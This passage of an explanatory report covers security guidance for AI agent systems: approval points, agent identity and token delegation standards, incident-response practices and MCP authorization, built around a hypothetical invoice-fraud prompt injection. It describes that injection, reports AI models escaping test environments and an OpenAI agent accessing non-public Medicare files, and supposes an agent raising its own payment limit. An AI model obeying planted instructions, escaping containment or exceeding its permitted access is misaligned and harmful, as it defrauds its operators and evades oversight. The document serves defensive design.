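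The six agencies ask for fresh proof of identity only before privileged calls, which is a reasonable compromise given the delay that worried Chandramouli and Butcher. A payments agent makes few calls, and each may move thousands of dollars, so a short delay does the company almost no harm.

These measures are much less useful when the attacker works through the agent. In the procurement scenario, the attacker succeeds by sending the agent carefully worded requests. The agent would prove its identity correctly each time, with a fresh credential and an entry in the registry. The fraudulent invoice payment would pass all five measures for the same reason.

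Two recommendations outside access control address the problem more directly. The agencies advise organisations to confirm critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources, and to make agents show where the key parts of an answer came from. The company would catch the fraud if it confirmed account numbers this way, using its own supplier records as a source. However, the document lists more than a hundred practices without ranking them, and the company has to decide which parts of an output are critical.

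### Low-risk work and reversible actions

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including shrinking or dropping a process that has little value. Zero trust has no equivalent advice because it deals with how a program gets access, not whether the program should be doing the job.

Taken literally, the advice rules out the payments agent. That may be right, because paying an approved invoice to a listed account takes no judgement and a conventional program could do it. The company would keep the reading agent, which deals with untidy documents, and remove the only agent that can spend money.

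The rest of the guidance doesn't entirely fit this rule, because it includes safeguards for high-stakes actions that, under the rule, no agent should take. The agencies may expect companies to give agents riskier work than the guidance advises. They also ask for mechanisms to stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities on its own.

Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility, resilience and containment ahead of efficiency. They recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that staff can go back to one that worked. Restoring an earlier version would not reverse a payment the agent had already made, but a company could hold any transfer to a new account for two working days so that a clerk could cancel it. A confidential file cannot be made secret again once an agent has read it or sent it to a stranger.

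### Human approval points

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend human approval points for actions that are hard to undo, such as system resets, connections to outside networks and the deletion of important records. These approval points are similar to the checkpoints in Singapore's framework. The agencies also recommend quarantining requests to delete logs until someone has reviewed them. They advise organisations to classify actions by possible impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match.

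The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In the invoice case, if the payments agent could decide which payments were unusual enough to show the clerk, a planted instruction might cause it to treat this one as routine. A rule in ordinary software, such as "hold every payment to a new account", doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

Approval points work only if people consider what they are approving. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn in NIST's *Back to the Future* that relying on them too heavily leads to "consent fatigue". They compare it to an attack on two-factor login in which a criminal who has someone's password keeps sending login requests to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. An agent that asks too often trains its user to click "allow" without reading, to keep the work moving. The log then records the user's consent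 to something they never considered, which undermines the accountability that approval was supposed to provide. Agents can also use requests for input to ask for passwords, and may then be able to impersonate the user.

Fisher and Galluzzo focus mainly on requests for access to new data and tools. These are hard for a clerk to judge, because the clerk may not know whether an agent needs a particular folder. Requests to approve an action are often easier. Most clerks could decide whether to pay $9,000 into an account that the screen marked as new.

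The six agencies limit mandatory approval mostly to high-impact or costly actions, so their advice is compatible with NIST's objection. But they also recommend control points throughout an agent's workflow, and that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. A company that applied all of this advice liberally could easily produce the stream of requests that Fisher and Galluzzo describe.

One remedy is to narrow an agent's permissions in advance so that it has less reason to ask. Another, which AI developers are working on, is what NIST calls an approved "flight plan" for the agent's actions. The plan can reduce the number of requests and keep sensitive information out of them. No standard covers the subject yet.

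In the invoice system, a flight plan might list every payment for the month, with its supplier, amount and account. At a thousand payments every six months, approving each one separately would mean about 170 requests a month. With a plan, the clerk would approve the batch once and review only the exceptions, perhaps three or four payments to new accounts, and would have time to telephone those suppliers.

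The plan is useful only if it meets two conditions. Its account numbers must come from the verified supplier list, because otherwise the clerk might approve the attacker's account along with 169 genuine ones. Software outside the agents must also enforce the plan, so that the payments agent can't change it after the clerk has approved it.

A reader commenting on the article notes that an agent may switch tools, hand work to another agent or use a different data source after a person has approved the task, and that asking again at every change would bring back the fatigue. For invoices, the company can avoid this by approving the result, a payment to a particular account, instead of each step, but open-ended tasks have no fixed result to approve.

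### Agents that check other agents

ASD's ACSC and its partners also propose using agents as checkers, which, unlike people, don't get tired of approving things. A second agent could compare each new task with the organisation's policy before the first one carries it out, and several agents could check one another's output. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by more than one agent. For high-stakes actions, they suggest a person's approval as well.

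This helps less if the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctored invoice has a 5 per cent chance of deceiving an agent. If two agents fail independently, the chance that it deceives both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But if both use the same model and read the same invoice, wording that deceives one will probably deceive the other, and the chance could be close to 5 per cent.

The company would do better to give the checking agent only the proposed payment and the supplier's file, so that the hidden line never reaches the agent and can't deceive it. But the check is then just a comparison of two account numbers, which doesn't require a model. Checking agents are more useful for vaguer questions, such as whether two differently worded bills are for the same delivery.

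The agencies warn that a compromised agent may exploit the trust between agents and the procedures they use to reach agreement, and they recommend several independent monitoring systems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, in the October guidance, the three US agencies caution developers against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress earlier that month that developers had come to do almost exactly that because researchers have more data than they can review.

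### Hazard analysis of the whole system

Every component of the invoice system did its job, so checking them one at a time would miss the fault. The six agencies therefore recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of finding hazards in how a system's parts control and send information to one another. STPA has a security extension, STPA-Sec, and a companion method for investigating incidents, CAST.

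An STPA of the invoice system might run like this:

1. The analysts name the loss they want to prevent and the condition that leads to it. The loss is money paid to someone other than the supplier. The dangerous condition is a payment order containing an account that no independent source has confirmed.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The clerk starts the run, the orchestrator directs the agents, and the payments agent instructs the bank. The clerk gets back a list of suppliers and amounts.
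3. For each command, they ask when it would be harmful to give it, to leave it out, or to give it too early, too late or for too long. "Pay" is harmful if the account is unconfirmed. "Stop" is useless if the clerk gives it after the bank has paid.
4. They work out how each harmful command could come about. Tracing the account number backwards, they arrive at an email from outside the company.

The analysts would find two faults: the unconfirmed account and a list that doesn't show the clerk where the money is going. They wouldn't need to assume that a program had failed or that anyone had broken in. A review of permissions has no step that would reveal either fault.

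STPA only identifies the problem, and the company still has to turn the result into a rule at the bank interface. The quality of the analysis also depends on the people doing it. An agent that chooses its own tools makes the diagram harder to draw, since the connections may change from one task to the next. The agencies include the method in their advice on preparing for future risks, so it is probably more a good engineering practice than something an auditor will soon ask for.

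### Ten practices for incidents

The October guidance followed a summer of AI security incidents. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened.

NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with CISA and the NSA, sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

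The table gives hypothetical examples in which the payments agent, without any planted instruction, finds a way to raise its own payment limit so that it can finish the monthly batch.

| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and staff readiness | The company stores the limit where the agent cannot change it, and rehearses suspending the agent |
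| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors | An alert reports any change to the limit, and the agent cannot turn the alert off |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Staff save the logs and suspend the agent |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Testers confirm that the agent can no longer raise the limit |
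| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | The company tells its bank and any supplier affected, informs the authorities and publishes an account |

Many of the technical controls under the first practice are familiar from zero trust. Developers should limit an agent's access to what the task needs, allow network connections only to listed destinations where possible, and route them through a monitored gateway. They should also discard computing environments after one use, restrict communication between agents, and be able to stop an agent quickly. Each agent should receive clear instructions about the limits of its task, though these work only if the model follows them.

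Under one of these controls, developers are to build security on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Rose and colleagues make the more usual assumption that an attacker may already be inside the network, whereas here the threat is the organisation's own agent, which has valid credentials and no attacker directing it. The six agencies recommended testing agents in a sandbox before release, but after the summer's escapes, developers can't assume a sandbox is secure simply because they built it for testing.

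For the second practice, developers agree on a way to score the severity of incidents, run drills, open a channel for outsiders to report problems, and work with independent auditors. Johnson adds that the guidance calls for policies on when to shut down a model or a test, and for executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project once they know the risks.

### What counts as a control incident

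NIST and its partners define an "SI control incident" (SI means AI) as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside the organisation is affected. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. The agencies don't treat actions caused by prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, because the attacker's text counts as an instruction. An unauthorised payment that an agent makes on its own can be a control incident, but the payment to the account in the hidden line isn't.

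The distinction is sensible because the two kinds of incident need different investigations. An attack has a human culprit, and organisations already have procedures for attacks. When an agent oversteps its limits unprompted, investigators have to examine its training and controls instead. But when the company first discovers the missing money, nobody knows whether the invoice contained a hidden instruction. In either case, staff should suspend the agent, save the logs and call the bank, then classify the incident later.

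The NSA's announcement makes the distinction even less clear. It describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026). The invoice fraud meets that description, since the clerk never intended to pay a stranger. The announcement also urges all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, a much wider audience than the document's own. A company that reads only the announcement could reasonably conclude that it should report a prompt injection under this scheme, which was designed for something else.

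### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, seven weeks after the six agencies published their guidance, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached the records of individual patients or clients, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

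OpenAI notified Services Australia, the affected agency, on 10 September. About two weeks later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems. Albanese said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government may have caused some of the delay, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

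The rule about low-risk work would have been little help here, because collecting health statistics sounds like a suitable task for an agent. The harm came from how the agent went about it, which the six agencies would class as a behaviour risk. The relevant safeguards are controls that stop an agent from moving into riskier activity on its own, and human approval before it connects to an outside network.

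Both safeguards would be awkward to apply. A research agent has to visit many websites, and a person who had to approve each one would soon click "allow" by reflex. A list of permitted sites might well have included the Medicare portal, because it publishes statistics that a health researcher would want. An effective list would have to distinguish the portal's public files from the others, and OpenAI might not know which files were public.

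The portal's owner does know. An enforcement point in front of the non-public files should refuse any visitor without permission, whether a person or an agent, so ordinary zero trust applies well here. It does not guarantee protection, because an agent that can find flaws in software may also find one in the enforcement point.

If no attacker was involved, the breach closely fits the October definition of a control incident. The agencies published the practices four months after the breach, so OpenAI can't be faulted for not following them, but they help identify what failed. If OpenAI noticed the access only in September, the weakness was in monitoring, which practices 3 and 4 cover. If it knew in June, the weakness was in reporting, and practices 8 and 9 would have called for it to contact Services Australia and notify government. All ten practices are voluntary, so a developer that waited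 twelve weeks today would not break any rule in the document.

### Organisations harmed by someone else's agent

Services Australia didn't train, test or deploy the agent, and most of the guidance is for organisations that do. Ariel Parnes (2026) makes this complaint about the October document in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, arguing that it leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

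The complaint is partly fair. The eighth practice covers coordination with affected parties, and the second includes a channel for receiving their reports. But both depend on the developer's cooperation, and an organisation can use the reporting channel only if it knows whose agent to report. A portal's administrator may not be able to tell an agent from any other visitor. Organisations in that position need advice on recognising an agent's activity in their logs, preserving evidence, finding the developer responsible and settling who pays for the investigation.

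In the agencies' defence, the developer is in the best position to act. It can see what the agent is doing, stop it and find out which other systems it has entered, while each victim sees only what happened on its own systems. Organisations that suffer a break-in can use existing guidance on cyberattacks, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. That guidance works reasonably well for fixing the security weakness, but less well for learning how far the agent got, because the developer has that information.

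NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May with more than 400 participants and published the findings as IR 8621, *Workshop on AI Incident Management* (2026). The report lists updating SP 800-61, the agency's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, among the next steps. It also mentions clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. Services Australia was none of these, so NIST would have to add a fourth group to cover it.

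## Agent identity and delegated authority

If agents had to present identities of their own, a portal's administrator could tell them from other visitors and find out who answers for them. NIST is working on such identities for agents inside an organisation. Its project also covers delegated authority, the permission that passes from a person to an agent and on to further agents and tools. In the invoice system, the clerk's permission to pay suppliers reaches the bank through the orchestrator and the payments agent, and it can be narrowed at each handover.

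### NIST's agent identity project

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed applying existing identity standards to agents. The project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the outline of Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

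The concept paper has five areas of interest:

- Identification: access systems should be able to tell agents from people.
- Authorisation: the organisation needs ways to grant rights to agents and enforce the limits.
- Delegation: each agent should have a link to the user it acts for.
- Logging: each action should have a link to the agent that took it.
- Data flows: the system should record where prompts and other inputs came from, so that a policy can take their origin into account.

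Only the work on data flows could stop the fraudulent payment, because a policy could block the use of an account number that came from an outside email. This work also has the least support from existing standards, since those listed in the paper mostly cover identity and access.

The project covers systems that take instructions, fetch further information and may then act. It excludes models that answer from their training alone and systems that only look up documents to improve an answer. The suggested use cases are office work, security and software development. They don't include payments, although the invoice system fits the definition.

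Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to enterprises, which can control both their agents and the systems those agents use. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources, but may cover public-facing agents later. The project would therefore not cover the Medicare breach or a supplier's agent that submits invoices. Although the limit leaves the portal administrator's problem unsolved, it is reasonable for a first demonstration because a company can issue credentials to its own agents but not to a stranger's.

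The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples. Two of the concept paper's questions are especially hard: how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action.

### Shortcuts with credentials

Many companies connect agents in whatever way is quickest. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes five weak practices, based on comments on the concept paper. Companies share people's credentials with agents, use long-lived keys, grant broad access, run agents under employees' local accounts and rely too heavily on human approval.

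The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) identifies credential sharing as the most pressing threat to agent systems. The foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, was answering a separate NIST request on agent security. Its members report that private equity firms let AI assistants use partners' logins to read documents about planned acquisitions, and that insurers let agents decide claims under human adjusters' names. These reports are anecdotal, and the response does not estimate how common the practice is. Credential sharing undermines accountability. If the payments agent used the clerk's login, the log would show that the clerk had paid the criminal.

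Long-lived credentials are convenient, but they give thieves more time to use them. An API key, a fixed code that a program uses to call a service, works for anyone who has a copy. NIST warns that companies often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. OpenID Foundation members have also seen companies store tokens with four-month lifetimes for agents, whereas the foundation recommends that most expire within minutes. A thief who steals a token halfway through its life can use it for two months if it lasts four months, but for only two and a half minutes if it lasts five minutes.

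Companies can't always avoid API keys. In March 2026, most language model developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required them for direct access to their models.

Broad access is riskier with agents than with conventional programs because an agent may try several ways to reach its goal, including using forgotten credentials it finds. An agent running under an employee's local account can do whatever that employee can do. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox or a hardened harness, which is software around the model that restricts its actions.

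The second post in NIST's series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on 27 October and moved from bad habits to design. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the September guidance covers how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. This guidance is probably the final version of IR 8587, which NIST described as a draft in August.

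### The standards behind a delegated payment

Engineers can build most of a secure delegation chain from finished standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes most of these standards as numbered documents called RFCs.

| Part | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | An identity for a running program | Published open specification |
| OAuth 2.0 | Tokens that grant limited access | Finished IETF standard; version 2.1 is a draft |
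| DPoP | Proof that the sender of a token is its rightful holder | Finished, RFC 9449 |
| Token exchange | A new token for the next step in a chain | Finished, RFC 8693 |
| Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) | A detailed description of the permitted action | Finished, RFC 9396 |
| Transaction tokens | The details of one transaction, carried from service to service | IETF draft |
| AuthZEN Authorization API | A common format for questions to a policy decision point | Final OpenID Foundation specification |

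SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives a running program a name within the organisation's domain and a short-lived credential to prove it. Software such as SPIRE checks the program and the machine it runs on before issuing the credential, so an agent needs no stored password. The credential identifies the program making a request but not whom it is working for.

An OAuth access token supplies that information. The company's authorisation server issues the token, and the agent presents it to the service it is calling. A typical token names a subject (the person whose authority the agent is using), an audience (the service that may accept the token) and an expiry time. It also lists scopes, which are broad permissions such as "make payments". The server signs the token so the recipient can detect changes. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone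 who holds them.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes a stolen token harder to use. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps one secret. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the agent signs a short statement that includes the address it is calling and the time, and the recipient checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who has only the token cannot produce the signature. DPoP does not stop an attacker who tricks the agent into making a bad request, because the agent signs that request itself.

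Token exchange lets a program trade the token it received for one that suits the next service. With impersonation, the new token names only the user, which hides the agent's involvement. With delegation, the token names the user as the subject and also lists the agent in a separate field for the acting party. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry paper with contributors from Google, IBM, Meta and others, prefers delegation for anything beyond simple tool calls.

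OAuth scopes are often too broad for payments, since a scope like "make payments" covers both $10 and $900,000. With Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), defined in RFC 9396 with a payment as an example, the token can contain a structured description of the action, such as an amount, a currency and the recipient's account. The bank interface can then compare the payment order with the token field by field.

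Transaction tokens carry details fixed at the start of a transaction through a series of services in one organisation, so later services can check those details themselves instead of relying on the previous caller. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding the acting agent's identity and an optional field for "operational constraints" on the agent. It is an individual's draft with no formal standing.

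AuthZEN standardizes the exchange between a policy enforcement point and a policy decision point. The enforcement point sends the subject, action, resource and any relevant context, and receives a decision. A company could therefore replace its policy software without rewriting every service. It would still have to write the policy and include the facts the policy needs in each request, since the decision point cannot check an account number that the request omits.

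Work on combining these parts is at an earlier stage. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use workload identities and OAuth together for agents without a new protocol. The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted this draft and replaced it with its own version.

### From the clerk to the bank

Suppose one of the month's invoices is a $9,000 bill from a stationery supplier. The table shows simplified tokens for paying it, with illustrative figures. The reading and records agents would have separate tokens that give access only to the mailbox and the purchase orders, respectively.

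| Field | Clerk to orchestrator | Orchestrator to payments agent | Payments agent to bank interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Accounts clerk | Accounts clerk | Accounts clerk |
| Acting party | None | Orchestrator | Payments agent; the orchestrator appears as an earlier actor |
| Audience | Orchestrator | Payments agent | Bank interface |
| Permitted amount | $900,000 in total | Up to $9,000 | Exactly $9,000, once |
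| Permitted payee | Any supplier on the verified list | The stationery supplier | The account listed for the stationery supplier |
| Expiry | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

The payment goes through like this:

1. The clerk signs in and approves the monthly run. The authorisation server issues a token for the whole batch, which is worth $900,000.
2. The records agent matches the invoice to a purchase order. The orchestrator then asks the server for a token that the payments agent can accept. The server verifies the orchestrator's identity, checks that the batch has at least $9,000 left, and issues a token for this supplier only.
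3. The payments agent exchanges that token for one addressed to the bank interface. The server looks up the supplier's account on the verified list and writes it into the new token.
4. The bank interface checks the signature, audience, expiry time and DPoP proof. It compares the payment order with the token, consults the policy decision point and sends the order to the bank.

Narrowing a token's authority limits what a thief could do with it. A thief with the clerk's token and the matching key could misuse up to $900,000, but only by paying listed suppliers. The final token can only be used to pay the stationery supplier what the company owes it.

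Step 3 determines whether the fraud succeeds. If the server copied the account number from the payments agent's request, the final token would contain the attacker's account and a valid signature. The bank interface would find that the payment order matched the token and send the money. RAR provides a field for the account number, but the company must decide where that number comes from.

The Coalition for Secure AI's main example is an agent that processes invoices. Its sample rule allows a payment if the agent is acting for an accounts payable analyst, the amount is at most $5,000, the supplier is approved and a risk score is below 70. A $4,000 payment to an attacker's account could meet all these conditions, because the invoice names a genuine, approved supplier. The rule should also require the account number to match the one on file for that supplier.

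The same paper describes a prompt injection that makes an invoice agent alter supplier records before paying. The invoice company should therefore deny all its agents permission to edit the verified list.

Delegating authority does not automatically narrow it. RFC 8693 lets the authorisation server decide what the new token permits, so a carelessly configured server could issue the payments agent a token for the whole batch. The Coalition for Secure AI says that permissions should narrow at each step and must never exceed those of the person delegating them. The OpenID Foundation warns that permissions can instead widen, as when an agent able to act as both an email agent and a finance agent gains the access of both.

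### Earlier actors in the chain

In simplified form, the final token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "accounts-clerk",
  "aud": "bank-interface",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "payment",
    "amount": "9000.00 USD",
    "payee_account": "account on verified list"
  }],
  "exp": "10:06"
}
```

The outer "act" entry names the current actor, and the inner one names an earlier actor. RFC 8693 requires the bank interface to base its access decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. The token lists earlier actors only for information.

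This keeps the decision simple but discards useful evidence. If the company learned that an attacker had compromised the orchestrator, it might want to refuse every payment that had passed through the orchestrator. The orchestrator's name is in the token, but a bank interface that followed the standard could not refuse a payment for that reason. The company could program the interface to do so anyway, but it could not expect other organisations' services to do the same.

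Some systems don't record the chain of delegation. In an OpenID Foundation example, a request passes from a person through several agents, and the last service may see only that "Agent D" sent the request, with no record of the person or the other agents.

One remedy is for the authorisation server to decide earlier, when the orchestrator requests the second token. The server can refuse the request or impose tighter limits. The recipient has to consider those limits because they become main fields of the next token. This works well if one server handles every exchange, but a chain that crosses several companies may involve several servers, each with its own policy.

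The Coalition for Secure AI recommends limiting how many times authority can be handed from one agent to another. A company would enforce this limit through short token lifetimes, restricted audiences and limits on token exchange. The OpenID Foundation wants each system to be able to verify both the current agent and the original person, and wants privileges to shrink along the chain. Transaction tokens could help by carrying details of the original request through the chain, but they are meant for use within one organisation and would not normally be sent to an outside party such as a bank.

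Early decisions by the invoice company's own authorisation server should be enough to control who passes authority to whom. But the reading agent, the source of the fraud, appears in none of these three tokens. Even a complete chain would omit it, because it passed on an account number rather than authority.

### Withdrawing authority

A clerk who notices a suspicious invoice will want to stop the run at once. That can be difficult when a service accepts any unexpired token with a valid signature. The service does not need to contact the authorisation server, so it may keep accepting the token after the clerk has withdrawn permission.

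Suppose the clerk cancels the run at 10:00, just after the payments agent receives its ten-minute token. If the server keeps exchanging that token without checking whether the clerk's permission still stands, the agent could get a one-minute bank token just before 10:10 and use it until almost 10:11. If the server checks at every exchange, it will issue no bank tokens after 10:00, and any it has already issued will expire by 10:01.

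To stop the remaining payments sooner, the server has to notify the bank interface directly. RFC 7009 defines a standard way for programs to request that a server cancel a token, but doesn't specify how to notify the services that accept the token. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a central revocation service or automatic messages to every service involved, so that cancelling one delegation also cancels those that came from it.

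The Coalition allows a grace period for operations already under way but favours quick revocation where the risk is high. Payments should have no grace period, because one could let through the order that the clerk is trying to stop.

Revocation is harder across organisations. If the payments agent delegated a currency conversion to another company's agent, the invoice company could not make the other company's services listen for cancellations. It could only limit how much authority it handed over and how long that authority lasted, as the Coalition advises.

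### Agents from other organisations

NIST, the Coalition for Secure AI and the OpenID Foundation agree that organisations should give agents their own identities, use short-lived credentials and build on existing identity systems. They differ mainly in how far their recommendations extend beyond a single company.

The Coalition proposes two ways to handle outside agents. A company can register an agent in advance and issue it a key, which gives strong assurance but takes time. Or the agent can present signed, time-limited credentials with each request, and the company can verify them without knowing the agent beforehand. The Coalition recommends cautious defaults for unknown agents, such as read-only access.

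It also proposes tying an agent's identity to its exact code and model in high-stakes settings. The agent would present a signed record of its software, and a separate check would confirm that the running software matches the record. If someone swapped the model, the agent would lose access to high-impact actions. This would help a company that relies on an agent's track record, because nobody could replace the model behind that record unnoticed. The check would not detect the hidden line in the invoice, which changes neither the code nor the model.

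The paper is less consistent about shared accounts. It tells organisations to eliminate them, but one of its three patterns for creating identities lets a group of collaborating agents share a single identity. If the three invoice agents shared an identity, the reading agent could gain access to the bank interface, and the log might not show which agent had made a payment.

The OpenID Foundation focuses on how an organisation decides whose credentials to accept. Before the bank can rely on the company's tokens, for example, it has to know which authorisation server may issue them and which keys that server uses. Many organisations keep lists of these servers and keys by hand. The foundation wants a "trust fabric", in which recognised authorities publish signed information about servers, their keys and the limits on what they may issue. A service would follow the signatures back to an authority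 it trusts and refuse the request if any check failed.

The OpenID Foundation gives OpenID Federation, one of its own standards, as an example of a suitable system. The foundation has an interest in promoting the standard, but acknowledges that it does not address prompt injection or replace policy decision and enforcement points.

A trust fabric could still help the company reject invoices that an attacker had altered, if each supplier's agent signed its invoices with a key that the company could trace to the supplier. But a criminal who had broken into the supplier's system could sign an invoice with a false account number, so the company would need to keep its verified list.

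The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026), a summary of its full response, argues that teams will cut corners if security requirements are too burdensome, and asks NIST to point organisations towards practical standards rather than impose strict mandates. But the full response also asks for explicit maximum token lifetimes in any guidance. That would be a useful exception, because an auditor can check a specific limit much more easily than a general instruction to use short-lived credentials.

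### Authority for a particular payment

Some readers of *Back to the Future* objected that establishing an agent's identity is not enough. In a comment on NIST's post, David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies distinguishes an agent's identity and access from its authority to take a particular action. Forbes argues that a system should check each consequential action against recognised authority before carrying it out, and should not proceed if it cannot establish that authority.

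Identity standards can partly answer this objection. The final token in the invoice chain permits a single payment of a set amount to a specified account. If the bank interface enforces those details, the payments agent needs a token for that specific payment as well as a valid identity and a general right to pay.

The standards do not specify who has authority to choose the account that receives a supplier's payment. The clerk who approved the monthly payment run may never have seen the account number. In a well-designed system, that authority comes from the employees who verify suppliers' bank details and maintain the list of them. The authorisation server can include their decision in a token but cannot check whether it was correct.

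Adding a statement of the agent's purpose would not help much. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests an optional intent field, with "process_invoice" as an example, but that description would still be accurate when the payments agent paid the attacker.

The objection is stronger for open-ended work, such as asking the assistant to sort out a problem with a supplier, because nobody can write a detailed token before knowing which actions the task will need. A broad token would lose most of the protection that narrowing provides. The assistant could instead request a new token before each consequential step, with fixed rules deciding routine requests and the manager deciding expensive ones. A token for cancelling an order would name that order and expire within minutes, but the manager would still have to judge whether to cancel it.

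## The Model Context Protocol and connections between agents

When the payments agent presents its token to the bank interface, both programs need to use the same message format. The most common format for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. A second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to one another. Both protocols support many of the checks that zero trust requires, but a system can conform to either one without performing those checks.

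### Listing and calling tools

In MCP, the host is the application that runs the model, and a server is a program that offers tools. Each client inside the host manages the connection to one server, so a host that uses three servers has three clients. The payments agent's host might have a client for a server that passes requests to the bank.

The client sends a "tools/list" request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The model chooses a tool on the basis of this information. The client then sends a "tools/call" request and passes the result back to the model. A simplified call from the payments agent might look like this:

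```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_supplier",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier_id": "stationery-014",
      "amount_cents": 900000
    }
  }
}
```

This tool has no input for an account number because the server takes the account from the verified supplier list. But a tool that accepted any account number from the model would also conform to MCP.

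The specification marks its formal rules with words in capitals. MUST is a requirement, SHOULD is a recommendation and MAY is an option.

### An authorised connection

According to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), MCP began with no mandatory authentication, adopted a framework based on OAuth in March 2025, and required servers to check a token's audience from June 2025. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, adds a check on who issued an authorisation response and deprecates the method clients use to register themselves, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

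Suppose the records agent connects for the first time to a server that provides purchase orders. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out these steps:

1. Refusal: the client sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and returns the address of a document about itself. It can also name the scopes the client needs.
2. Discovery: the document tells the client which authorisation server to use. The client then fetches that server's own description.
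3. Registration: the client needs an ID that the authorisation server accepts. The company can register the client in advance, or the client can give the web address of a document that describes it. With the deprecated method, dynamic client registration, the client signs itself up.
4. Consent: the client creates a one-time secret and opens the clerk's browser at the authorisation server. Its request includes a fingerprint of the secret and the address of the purchase-order server. The clerk signs in and approves.
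5. Token: the browser brings back a short code. If the response names its issuer, the client checks that this is the authorisation server it chose. It then exchanges the code and the secret for a token that names the purchase-order server as its audience.
6. Validation: the client sends the token with every request. The purchase-order server checks that the token is valid and intended for it. If the token lacks a necessary scope, the client can ask for more access.

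The one-time secret, used in a technique called PKCE, stops an attacker who intercepts the authorisation code from exchanging it for a token. The issuer check makes it harder for a malicious authorisation server to obtain a code that a legitimate one issued.

The clerk approves the connection once, and the agent can then make any call the token permits until the token expires. That could be a long time, because the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* recommends short-lived access tokens but does not require them.

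### Why a server must not pass on a token

Suppose the company keeps its purchase orders in a cloud accounting service, and the purchase-order server fetches them from there. MCP forbids the server from forwarding the token it received from the records agent, even though that token is valid. The server has to use a separate token from the accounting service's own authorisation server.

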